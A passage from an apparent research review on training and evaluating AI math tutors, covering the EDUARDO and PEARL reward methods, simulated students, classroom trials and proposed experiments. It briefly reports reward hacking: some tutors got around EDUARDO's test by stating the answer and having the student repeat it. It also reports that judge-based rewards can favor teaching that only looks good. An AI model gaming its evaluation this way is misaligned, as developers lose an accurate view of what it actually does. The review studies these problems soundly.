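| 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

A developer who uses this method has to decide how much of the student's success to give up, and a larger penalty doesn't always make the tutor reveal the answer less often. That success is also hard to interpret, because a student can succeed by copying an answer from the screen without learning anything. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a delayed transfer test would measure learning better.

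### How EDUARDO tests the student

Macina and colleagues changed the test so that copying the answer no longer helps. Their simulated student is Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that stays the same throughout. It receives no instruction to act confused, so its mistakes are its own. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The student attempts a problem 16 times without help.
2. The tutor and student discuss a similar problem, with up to 11 messages from the tutor. The tutor doesn't receive the answer and has to solve the problem itself.
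3. A program replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)". The student then attempts the first problem another 16 times and can look back only at its own messages.
4. A judge model reads the original conversation and checks whether the tutor broke either of two rules.

In one pair of problems, the tutor teaches the student to add up the prime factors of 85,085, which total 53. The student is then tested on the same sum for 34,034, which is 50. Repeating 53 would be wrong, but the same method works for both. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote these test problems, and Macina and colleagues kept a problem only if Gemini got the same answer when solving it again in a new conversation. They published 8,671 pairs.

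Hiding the tutor's words matters because the student is a language model, which can draw on a conversation only by rereading it. When the student is tested afterwards, it can see its own messages but not the tutor's. If the tutor explains the method and the student replies only "OK", the student has nothing useful to reread.

The first rule, which Macina and colleagues call a gate, requires accuracy. The tutor fails if it says something false, confirms a wrong step, rejects a right one, or lets the conversation end without addressing a student's error. The second gate forbids handing over the solution. The tutor fails if it gives the final answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or sets out the whole solution. It still fails if it does any of these in the form of a question. But the tutor may name the method after the student has made an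 attempt, or demonstrate it on a different example.

The first gate covers much of what a tutor should do about a false premise. It rules out both leaving the error in place and overcorrecting. It allows the tutor to point out the error directly or to use Socratic redirection to get the student to correct it.

During development, some tutors got around the test by stating the answer and asking the student to repeat it, which put the answer in the student's own messages. The first gate therefore also fails a tutor that asks the student to repeat something the tutor supplied.

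### How the reward works

The reward is based on how much of the possible improvement the student made:

gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

If the student solves the test problem in 4 of 16 attempts before the conversation and 10 of 16 after it, the shares are 0.25 and 0.625. The gain is (0.625 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.5, so the student made half of the improvement it could have made. If the student does no better than before, the gain is the second share minus the first. For example, a fall from 4 correct attempts to 2 gives a gain of −0.125.

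A positive gain also shrinks if the tutor writes too much. This happens when a message exceeds 150 tokens (the words and parts of words that a language model processes) or when the tutor's private reasoning before a message exceeds 512 tokens. If every message had 225 tokens and the reasoning stayed within its limit, a gain of 0.5 would shrink by 20 percent, to 0.4.

If the tutor fails either gate, the reward is −0.2 regardless of the student's gain. For example, if the student improves from 4 correct attempts to 10 but the tutor confirmed one of the student's errors, the tutor gets −0.2 instead of 0.5.

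### What the trained tutors did

Macina and colleagues used the same settings to train four models, with 4, 9, 14 and 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They tested them on 494 new problems with the same simulated student. They also had each model write the next reply in 500 MathDial conversations, and a separate scoring model compared each reply with the human tutor's.

| Tutor | Average gain | Solution handed over | Reply beat the human tutor's |
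|---|---|---|---|
| 4B before training | 0.10 | 17% | 30% |
| 4B after training | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| 27B before training | 0.22 | 9% | 82% |
| 27B after training | 0.29 | 9% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.21 | 5% | 75% |
| TutorRL | 0.13 | 83% | 67% |

The 4B model's first two figures before training are unreliable, because 70 percent of its messages reached the student empty. The largest trained model did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro in the MathDial comparison and used much less private reasoning than before training, so students would wait less for a reply. But in conversations from Eedi, the 27B model beat the human tutor less often after training (82 percent) than before (84 percent), and the 14B model hardly improved on either set.

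Macina and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and retrained the 4B model to see what each part contributed.

| Version of the 4B tutor | Average gain | Solution handed over | Reply beat the human tutor's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Tested on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

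Without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution in 61 percent of dialogues, and the student gained almost as much as with them. The 13 percent in the third row is not a real improvement, because 27 percent of that tutor's messages were empty and many of its dialogues were cut short. Macina and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences between the rows could be due to chance.

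The EDUARDO paper concludes that rewarding learning is not enough to make a tutor teach rather than give away the solution. The simulated student gained about 0.24 whether it worked out the solution or copied it, so the reward did not favor teaching until the gates penalized giving the solution away.

This also limits what EDUARDO can show about whether a tutor should question or tell. The case for questioning depends on students learning more when they find an error themselves, but the simulated student showed no such advantage. The trained tutors avoid telling because the gates forbid some kinds of it, and the experiment did not find that telling teaches less.

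### Which teaching moves grew and which vanished

Macina and colleagues also classified the 27B model's teaching moves in TutorMoments, a set of simulated lessons based on real tutoring transcripts.

| Teaching move | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a guiding question | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to justify something | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
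| Supplying an answer | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Affirming what the student did | 1.7% | 2.0% |

In one lesson, a student had to decide which of two number sequences was arithmetic. The original model explained that one sequence kept adding 2 while the other kept multiplying by 2, then told the student which option to tick. The trained model asked for the key difference between the sequences, and the student explained it.

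The gates account for the tutor explaining less and supplying fewer answers. But no rule mentioned asking for justification, so the tutor probably learned to ask because a student who explains a step leaves a note that the student can use in the test.

The tutor stopped setting the student independent work altogether. Human tutors set such work so that students come to need less help, but the benefit appears over several problems, and each EDUARDO conversation covers only one. Affirmations stayed rare because the reward did not depend on how the student felt.

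### PEARL: rewarding how the teaching looks

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, reward the quality of the conversation and give the student no post-test. A judge model reads each dialogue and scores eight qualities:

- accuracy
- not giving away the answer
- completeness
- keeping information manageable
- Socratic guidance
- getting the student to reflect on their own reasoning
- adapting to the student
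- emotional support

An unfinished dialogue earns nothing. Training gives each quality equal weight, so that one with widely varying scores can't dominate the others.

The tutor's average score, as graded by Gemini 3.1 Pro, rose from 69.1 to 84.2 out of 100. The largest gains were in avoiding giveaways (41.1 to 76.5) and encouraging reflection (37.0 to 82.6). Experienced teachers also compared whole conversations without knowing which tutor had written them. They preferred PEARL to its original model 66 percent of the time, with ties counted as half. But they preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, which had no PEARL training, over PEARL in more than half of the comparisons.

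Judges of this kind can lead a tutor to ask too many questions. Before Chang and colleagues added a penalty for length, the average dialogue had grown to 15 rounds. The penalty cut the average to 6.9, but the score for Socratic guidance fell from 93.3 to 88.6. Pupils on Eedi quickly got tired of questions, so a real pupil might well have left before the fifteenth round.

PEARL's rules are less strict than EDUARDO's about explaining. They let the tutor explain directly when a student is still stuck after several attempts or asks for an explanation, which is a sensible way to treat a student who says "Just tell me".

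A tutor could earn PEARL's reward for a conversation that looks like good teaching but leaves the student's belief unchanged. EDUARDO's test is meant to prevent this, but it could hardly distinguish teaching the student from just telling them the answer. EDUARDO therefore also depends on a judge model's assessment of whether the tutor behaves as it should.

### How simulated students differ from real ones

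A simulated student doesn't get bored or embarrassed, and it can't forget a lesson overnight. It may also abandon a mistake too easily. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) had seven models play students who had made an error, and gave them three kinds of feedback. If the student adds the numerators and denominators in 1/2 + 1/4, relevant feedback mentions a common denominator, irrelevant feedback talks about multiplication, and the third kind says only that the answer is wrong. A student with a real misconception should change to the right answer mainly after the relevant feedback.

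On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.1 8B, which is also EDUARDO's student, changed to the right answer 73 percent of the time after relevant feedback, 68 percent after irrelevant feedback and 59 percent when told only that it was wrong. Most of the larger models did so more than 90 percent of the time whatever the feedback. Do and colleagues think the models simply solved the problem again from their own knowledge. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty that a model can't "unknow" what it has learned in order to reason like a beginner.

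This criticism applies only partly to EDUARDO, whose student isn't playing a role and often can't solve the test problem. But if the student improves after almost any feedback, that would help explain why such different tutors produced similar gains. It would also fit the *MisconceptDialogue* experiment, in which a wrong diagnosis worked as well as a correct one.

Simulated students also talk differently from children. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared them with real pupils on Eedi at the same points in the same conversations. Real pupils wrote about four words at a time. Models that were only told to act like a student wrote more, asked for information more often and gave too many correct answers. When the real pupil had made an error, these models made the same one at most about 3 percent of the time, unless they had seen a summary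 of how the pupil behaved. Models trained on real dialogues were more realistic in most ways but still rarely made the pupil's error. Scarlatos and colleagues recommend testing any educational AI tool with real students before using it widely.

Better simulated students may be possible. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate model to imitate each of 60 real learners of chess, English writing or mathematics. In chess, the models predicted the player's actual move 51 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for GPT-5.4 when it was told to imitate the player. After good advice from a tutor, they changed to the recommended move 91 percent of the time. Human experts also rated a chess tutor trained with one of these models above one trained with GPT-5.4. But a simulated student that follows good advice 91 percent of the time may be too easy to teach, and it would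 also need testing with bad advice.

A more basic problem for false premises is that these simulated students mostly try to solve mathematics problems and seldom ask about something they have misunderstood. In PEARL's simulations, only 1.7 percent of the student's messages after the first showed a misconception, and 11.1 percent asked for help or clarification. A tutor trained this way gets very little practice with questions like "Why does 1/2 + 1/3 make 2/5?"

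### A proposed training set-up for false premises

A developer could adapt EDUARDO to give a tutor this practice. The set-up below is a new proposal, and nobody has tested it.

Each false-premise question would be paired with an almost identical true-premise one, as in Hu and colleagues' FalseQA. "Why does 1/2 + 1/3 make 2/5?" would go with "Why does 1/2 + 1/3 make 5/6?" The summer question would appear once from a student in London and once from a student in Sydney. Some students should leave out where they live, so that the tutor learns to ask or to name the month.

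The simulated student should hold the false belief and change its mind only for a relevant reason. Training can help with this. When Do and colleagues trained Llama on examples of the right behaviour, it became much better at distinguishing relevant feedback from other kinds on arithmetic problems, but only slightly better on Eedi's questions. A pre-test would confirm that the student has the false belief before the conversation starts.

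**The test should depend on the belief.** For fractions, the student could work out 2/3 + 1/4. The faulty rule gives 3/7, and the right answer is 11/12. For the seasons, the student could say which of two planets has stronger seasons. The first has a tilted axis and stays at the same distance from its star. The second has an upright axis, and its distance varies as slightly as the Earth's does. A student who thinks that distance causes the seasons will choose the second planet, but the right answer is the first. A student who guesses will be right half the time, so the test needs several such items. The student in Sydney should also have to say when the Earth is closest to the Sun, to check that the tutor hasn't talked them out of a true belief.

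**Two separate penalties.** The tutor would lose *m* for confirming a false premise or leaving it in place, and *w* for rejecting a true one. Suppose that the tutor thinks there is a chance *q* that the premise is false, and that correcting it and letting it pass would otherwise earn the same reward. Correcting is better when

q·m > (1 − q)·w, or q > w / (m + w).

If the penalties for missing an error and for overcorrecting are equal, the tutor should correct any premise that is more likely false than true. If missing an error is penalized twice as heavily, it should correct any premise with more than a one in three chance of being false. The judge would apply the penalties only at the end of the conversation, so the tutor could ask a question first. The penalties would also need an exception for errors that don't matter, such as the myth about Einstein's school marks in a question about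 physics.

EDUARDO replaces the student's gain with a penalty of −0.2, but penalties should be added to any harm the student suffers. A tutor that persuaded a student in Sydney that the Earth is farthest from the Sun in January might cut the student's score from 15 out of 16 to 5 out of 16. The score would fall by 0.625, but the tutor would lose only 0.2.

If half the training questions have a false premise but only a fifth of real students' questions do, the tutor will learn to expect too many false premises. Counting each true-premise dialogue four times as heavily as each false-premise one would match the real proportion.

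EDUARDO's other rules would also need to change. The gate against handing over solutions should always let the tutor say that a premise is false and state facts the student can't work out, such as the date when the Earth is closest to the Sun.

Hiding the tutor's words during the test removes the tutor's correction but leaves the student's question, including its false premise, visible. A tutor that clearly corrected the premise would therefore get no credit if the student only answered "OK", even though a real student might have remembered the correction. To earn credit, the tutor would have to get the student to use the correction, for example by asking what it means for Sydney. That may be good teaching, but the test then favors questioning over direct correction. A developer who wants to compare the two should also run the test with the tutor's words visible, and then repeat the comparison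 with real students.

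## Trials in Turkey and Maryland: measuring learning apart from satisfaction

A comparison with real students has to test what they can do without the tutor, because neither their work during the lesson nor their opinion of it reliably shows how much they learned. A trial at a Turkish high school showed this especially clearly.

### Two chatbots in a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 students in mathematics classes (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, PNAS, 2025). An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), describes study sessions in which students first solved practice problems on material from previous lessons, then took an exam without AI. The sessions covered about 15 percent of the curriculum in each of three grades.

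The researchers randomly assigned students to one of three kinds of help during practice. The control group had only course notes and the textbook. A second group also had GPT Base, a GPT-4 chatbot that worked like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. The third group had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions to give hints instead of answers. Teachers had supplied hints and common mistakes for the problems, so GPT Tutor, like LearnLM on Eedi, had help diagnosing errors.

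| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with control | Exam score without AI, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Students did very well in practice with both chatbots, but their practice scores were a poor measure of what they had learned. They used GPT Base as a "crutch", in Bastani and colleagues' word, and did worse when they lost it. GPT Tutor avoided most of this harm, but students who used it did no better on the exam than those who had studied from the textbook.

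Students who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the control group, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam, though they had not. A satisfaction survey would therefore have made GPT Tutor look better than the textbook and would not have shown the harm from GPT Base.

GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in several ways at once, so the trial cannot show whether the hints, the teachers' notes on common mistakes or the withheld answers prevented the harm. The trial also compared kinds of help with assigned problems, and does not show how either chatbot responded to a student's false premise. Students took the exam in the same session as the practice, so their results are weak evidence of what they remembered weeks later.

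Unrestricted access to an AI tutor does not always harm learning. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomly assigned 334 university students to prepare for an exam with a textbook alone, with an AI tutor they could use only after reading independently, or with an AI tutor throughout. Access to the tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and unrestricted access worked better than restricted. These students were older than those in Turkey and could earn money for a good exam result, so they may have had more reason to use the tutor to understand the text.

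### The Maryland trial

A University of Maryland trial released in October 2026 had a more discouraging result. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in the autumn of 2025. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then chose at random which 15 would add an AI assistant to their course website and which 15 would teach without it. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor had selected.

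Liu and colleagues report results for the whole trial and for the groups in which the instructors taught exactly the same course. In the same-course groups, students with access to the assistant did worse on every measure in this table:

| Outcome | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 |
| Pages viewed on the course website | −0.37 |
| Days active on the website | −0.51 |
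| Participation in online activities | −0.90 |

A fall of 0.37 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Participation included discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments, so the decline is more worrying than if students had only stopped looking up deadlines. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large among students whose parents had not been to university. Across all the courses, the average loss in grades was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

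Liu and colleagues also sorted students' requests to the assistant by type. About 74 percent were for information, explanations or solutions, 11 percent were for practice or help preparing for tests, and only 0.7 percent were for feedback on the student's own work. Students therefore showed the assistant little of the reasoning in which a tutor might find a misconception. A request for an explanation could still contain a false premise, but these categories do not show how often one did.

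### Why the Maryland result is hard to interpret

The education professor Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 percent of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40 percent of those had a single session. Most of the use came from one or two science or mathematics courses. Bartanen argues that such a large effect from so little use is not believable.

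The size of the average loss supports this. If the assistant lowered only its users' grades, the 15 percent of students who used it would have to account for the whole loss of 0.29 standard deviations. Their grades would have to fall by about 1.9 standard deviations (0.29 / 0.15), enough to take an average student into the bottom 3 percent of the class, and a few conversations with a chatbot could hardly cause a drop that large.

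The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* reports that the findings held even for students who had access to the assistant but did not use it. If the effect is real, it must have come mostly from something other than students using the assistant. For example, having an official assistant might have encouraged students to use other chatbots, or instructors might have changed how they taught once they had it. Neither explanation would help a developer much in deciding how a tutor should word its replies.

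Chance is another possible explanation. The researchers randomly assigned instructors rather than students, and each instructor had about 80 students in the trial. A strict grader could lower the grades of all 80, and an instructor who set few online quizzes could lower students' participation. Random assignment balances such differences on average, but with 15 instructors in each group, the groups could easily differ by chance.

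The assistant also did little tutoring. By default it gave answers directly, and only two instructors had it set to guide students toward an answer at the end of the term. Liu and colleagues limit their findings to the assistant as the instructors set it up. The trial is a good reason not to assume that adding a chatbot to a course will help, but it is not evidence against Socratic redirection or correcting students. The University of Maryland similarly concluded that access to an AI tool is not by itself a form of instruction.

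*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes both the Maryland trial and another study Liu worked on, of a mathematics website with an AI tutor called Goblins. About 6,000 pupils in Arizona had access to Goblins. Those who solved more than 50 problems over the year scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a standard test than similar pupils who solved fewer or none. Nobody assigned pupils to use it more or less, so the keener pupils might have done better anyway. But half of the pupils solved more than 50 problems, perhaps because their teachers set them. A tutor's corrections can only help students who talk to it, so a trial has to report how many did.

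### When students feel they have learned less

In a 2019 paper, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues compared lectures with active learning in introductory physics at Harvard. In the active classes, students worked on problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions, while in the lectures they listened to the instructor explain the same material. Students learned more in the active classes but felt that they had learned less. They can mistake struggling with a problem for failure, and a smooth explanation for understanding. Muller saw the same mismatch with physics videos, where viewers called the less effective lectures clearer.

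Other data fit this pattern. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* found that 67.5 percent of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 percent in classes that mostly used lectures. The study did not randomly assign students, so the classes may have differed in other ways.

But students do not always prefer the worse lesson. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* repeated the comparison with medical students, who felt they had learned more from the active sessions. They had already finished at least one degree, and the researchers suggest that more advanced students may be better at judging their own learning. In a Harvard trial, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), students who used a carefully designed AI tutor learned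 more and felt more engaged than those in an active class. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, found that guidance on how to use an AI study assistant improved final-exam results and made students see the assistant as more useful, while encouragement alone did not raise midterm scores.

UMass Amherst describes an economics course in which one section of 29 students could use AI with guidance and another section of 28 could not. The students who could use AI were more engaged and confident, but their exam scores were no higher. With so few students, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

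A high rating can therefore go with more learning, less learning or no difference, so neither a high nor a low rating shows that a tutor teaches well.

Ratings are even less informative when a question contains a false premise, because students can't mark a tutor down for leaving an error uncorrected if they don't know it is an error. Students who are corrected know they were wrong and may enjoy the conversation less. Developers can still use ratings to learn that a tutor is rude, slow or exhausting, since students may stop using it for those reasons.

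### What rubric tests measure

Trials are slow and expensive, so developers often test tutors with rubrics, which list the qualities a good reply should have. People or language models grade each reply against the list. This measures whether a reply looks like good teaching to the graders.

In *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024) built one such test, MRBench, from 192 mathematics conversations that end with a student making a mistake or showing confusion. They collected 1,596 replies from seven language models and from human tutors. Four graders judged whether each reply identified and located the mistake, revealed the answer, gave useful guidance, made the next step clear, fitted the conversation, and sounded encouraging and human.

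| Tutor | Identified the mistake | Gave correct, relevant guidance | Kept the answer back | Sounded encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice human tutors | 43% | 12% | 80% | 90% |
| Expert human tutors | 76% | 67% | 91% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 76% | 53% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94% | 77% | 81% | 16% |

The models are old, but the novices' results are still instructive. The novices often wrote something like "this is a good try", which is pleasant but doesn't tell the student what went wrong. If tutors were rated only on whether they were encouraging, the novices would rank far above GPT-4. The row for experts should be read with some caution, because most of those replies came from MathDial, the collection of dialogues whose tutors were crowd workers.

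Graders do not always agree about a reply. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that graders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Maurya and colleagues' graders reached an average kappa of 0.71 on the 40 conversations that two people graded separately, a good level of agreement for such judgments. If chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement, they agreed about 86 percent of the time. But all four graders were computer scientists, and the researchers did not require teaching experience, so experienced teachers might have judged the replies differently.

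Two language models did far worse as graders. Their scores mostly correlated negatively with the human scores, so replies that people rated highly tended to get lower scores from the models. Maurya and colleagues tried only one set of instructions and two fairly small models, and newer models are better graders.

*TutorBench*, by Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, makes grading easier by providing a separate rubric for each of its 1,490 examples in six science and mathematics subjects. Experts wrote 3 to 39 criteria for each example, such as "The response reveals the final answer". A reply earns 5 points for meeting an important criterion and 1 for a minor one, and loses 5 for a serious fault. Its score is its total divided by the maximum possible.

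For the fraction question, an invented rubric might give 5 points for saying that the sum is not 2/5, 5 for suggesting a common denominator and 1 for a friendly tone, and subtract 5 for revealing 5/6. A friendly reply that does all four scores (5 + 5 + 1 − 5) / 11, or 55 percent. A friendly reply that only asks "Is 2/5 more or less than 1/2?" scores 1/11, or 9 percent, even if the student would find the error in the next message.

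ChatGPT's study mode scored 47 percent on TutorBench, compared with 55 percent for GPT-5 without study mode. Srinivasa and colleagues left study mode out of their main ranking because it often gave part of an explanation and ended with a question, while the test graded only one reply. But they also found that its complete replies met fewer criteria, so the format was not the only problem.

TutorBench's grader, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with human experts 78 percent of the time, slightly more than the experts agreed with each other (75 percent). These are raw percentages, so they can't be compared with MRBench's kappa. If graders would agree half the time by chance, 75 percent agreement is a kappa of only 0.5. EduFrameTrap's sycophancy graders disagreed even about whether a tutor had backed down, which shows how much a test's results can depend on its grader.

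*TutorMoments* (2026), from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, evaluates tutoring over several messages instead of one. Experienced teachers read 462 transcripts of real mathematics tutoring and marked moments when the tutor had to choose between giving more help and asking the student to think harder. A language model takes over at one of these moments and tutors a simulated student for five turns. Another model checks whether the first model's choice matches what most of the teachers recommended.

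Models told simply to tutor well tended to help too much. All seven did better when the instructions explained the choice. The human tutors in the transcripts asked for harder thinking in only 18 percent of the moments that called for it, but Ai2 warns against concluding that the models are better tutors, because the teachers had looked specifically for moments when the tutoring could have been better.

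Taking the majority view also hides real disagreement. If two teachers want a harder question and one wants more help, a model that agrees with the third teacher is marked wrong. The evaluation can't show whether the third teacher's choice would have taught the student more, because the student is simulated and takes no test.

MRBench is also a weak test of how tutors handle false premises because every conversation ends with a mistake or confusion, so a tutor that always tells students they are wrong would do well at identifying mistakes. TutorBench's feedback task also uses only incorrect solutions. To detect overcorrection, a rubric test needs to include students who are right, like the one in Sydney.

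### How seldom studies test learners

These benchmarks are typical of research on AI tutors. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) audited 88 studies of language-model tutors, published mainly between 2022 and August 2026. Of these, 77 (87.5 percent) judged the quality of the teaching, but only 34 (38.6 percent) measured any later result for a learner or a task. Even those results could be a student's behaviour in the conversation rather than learning.

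Adak and colleagues also classified each study by the strongest claim about learners that its evidence could support:

| Strongest evidence | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| A part of the tutor or a single reply works as intended | 12 |
| The teaching is of good quality | 49 |
| Behaviour or performance on a task changes afterwards | 17 |
| Real people learn more | 9 |
| Learning transfers to new material or lasts | 1 |

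Only ten studies therefore measured human learning, and only one of them tested transfer or delayed memory. Adak and colleagues do not treat the other 78 as failures, since a study of how to simulate students, for example, may make no claim about teaching them. But even among the 62 studies whose tutors followed an explicit teaching strategy, only ten measured what people learned.

Ruffle&Riley, a tutor also mentioned in the audit, engaged students more than reading did but gave them no significant short-term advantage in learning. Judges who graded only how engaging the conversations were would have missed the learning result.

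Research on AI in schools generally has the same shortage. According to *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer L O L G O P (2026), a Stanford University report, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, covered 800 studies, only 20 of which could show cause and effect. One finding was that students who practised for exams with general-purpose chatbots did worse on closed-book tests than those who used textbooks, as the GPT Base group did in Turkey.

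Combining many weak studies does not solve the problem. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 studies that pooled earlier research on AI in education. All 39 found a benefit, but the audit found serious flaws in them that peer reviewers had missed. Their agreement is less reassuring if they all pooled the same kinds of flawed studies.

### A proposed experiment on false-premise questions

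None of these trials randomly assigned how the tutor responded to a false premise. The experiment below is a new proposal for doing so, and nobody has run it.

Researchers would work with a platform where students ask an AI tutor questions in their own words. Before the trial, they would choose perhaps 40 common misconceptions in science and mathematics and write test questions for each. When a student first asks a question that assumes one of them, the platform would choose one of three replies at random. For the summer question, the replies could be:

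| Group | What the tutor does |
|---|---|
| Direct correction | Says that the Earth is farthest from the Sun in July, then explains the higher Sun and longer days |
| Answering as asked | Gives the same explanation without mentioning distance |
| Questioning, then correction | Asks up to three questions, starting with the season in Sydney, then gives the same correction and explanation |

Everyone should get the same explanation. Otherwise, a difference between the first two groups might come from a clearer explanation of the seasons rather than from the correction. The third group should always hear the correction, because questioning would seem less effective than it could be if some students never learned when the Earth is closest to the Sun.

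Some questions cannot go into all three groups. Answering "Why does 1/2 + 1/3 make 2/5?" as asked would teach the student something false, which would be unethical as well as uninformative. For questions like this, the platform should choose only between direct correction and questioning. Students whose questions were answered as asked should get the correction after the last test, and everyone should know beforehand that the platform is comparing different replies.

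The platform will sometimes misclassify a premise, so two teachers should later read each student's original question and decide whether its premise was false. They should not see the reply or the test results, so that any decision by the researchers to drop a question does not depend on which reply the student received.

The experiment should test true-premise questions separately. The student in Sydney would get a reply that confirms that the Earth is closest to the Sun in January, one that only explains the heat, or one that asks questions before confirming the premise. Students may take a question as a sign that they made a mistake, so questioning could make them doubt a true belief even when the tutor says nothing false. The researchers should also record how often the tutor would have rejected a true premise without the teachers' help.

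Four weeks later, all the students would take a test without help. Some questions would test the disputed belief, for example by asking in which month the Earth is closest to the Sun. Others would test transfer, such as the question about two planets' seasons in the proposed training set-up. The researchers should name the delayed transfer score as the main result before they start, so that they cannot choose whichever outcome looks best.

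A random half of the students would also take a test straight after the conversation. This would show whether a reply works at first but its effect then fades. The other half should skip this test, because answering questions can strengthen memory and might help them remember a correction they would otherwise have forgotten.

The researchers would report satisfaction separately from learning. Right after the conversation and before any test, students would rate how much they liked it and how much they thought they had learned. The platform would also record how long they spent and whether they left early. The researchers must still count students who leave early as part of their group. If they dropped everyone who got tired of the questions, they would be comparing the most patient students in one group with all the students in the others.

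### How many students it would need

The number of students depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. For a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups of equal size, the number in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level, at which researchers would wrongly report a difference in one trial out of 20 if none existed. The 0.84 comes from 80 percent power, a four in five chance of detecting a real difference. For d = 0.2, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392 students in each group.

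An effect of 0.2 is a reasonable target, though perhaps optimistic. Fischer and colleagues found an effect of 0.23 from having an AI tutor at all, and the difference between two sensible replies in one conversation may well be smaller. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would take four times as many students, or about 1,570 in each group.

Three groups allow three comparisons, and each one raises the risk of a false positive. A simple correction is to divide the 5 percent significance level by three, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.39 and the required sample to about 520 students per group. If a quarter of the students miss the final test, the researchers should start with about 690 per group, or nearly 2,100 in total.

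Finding these students would mean checking about 16,000 questions to get 2,100 with a false premise, if the rate is 13 percent, as in Wang and colleagues' sample from WildChat. The platform would have to check even more if the trial accepts only 40 misconceptions. This is feasible for a large platform but not for a single school.

A result in percentages needs a different formula. In the Eedi trial, pupils got the first question of the next unit right 60.7 percent of the time after human tutoring and 66.2 percent after supervised tutoring by LearnLM. To separate these two rates, with p₁ = 0.607 and p₂ = 0.662, researchers would need

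n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

This comes to about 1,200 observations for each kind of tutoring, while the trial had 376 and 328. The observations also have to be independent, which several answers from one student are not. If each student answered five questions after the same kind of reply, and the correlation between one student's answers were 0.2, the researchers would need 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many answers, or 2,160 from 432 students in each group.

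The true-premise part could be smaller if the researchers only want to detect fairly large harms. They would need about 430 students in each group to detect that a reply raises the share who give up a true belief from 5 to 10 percent. These students would be easy to find because true-premise questions are common.

This experiment would also avoid a problem in the assistance dilemma calculation. The calculation requires the probability that students who find an error themselves will remember the answer, but those students are probably stronger to begin with. The experiment instead compares everyone who was questioned, whether or not they found the error, with everyone who was corrected directly. If questioning does no better on the delayed transfer test, and the trial is large enough to rule out a useful advantage, a tutor can correct students directly and save them time.
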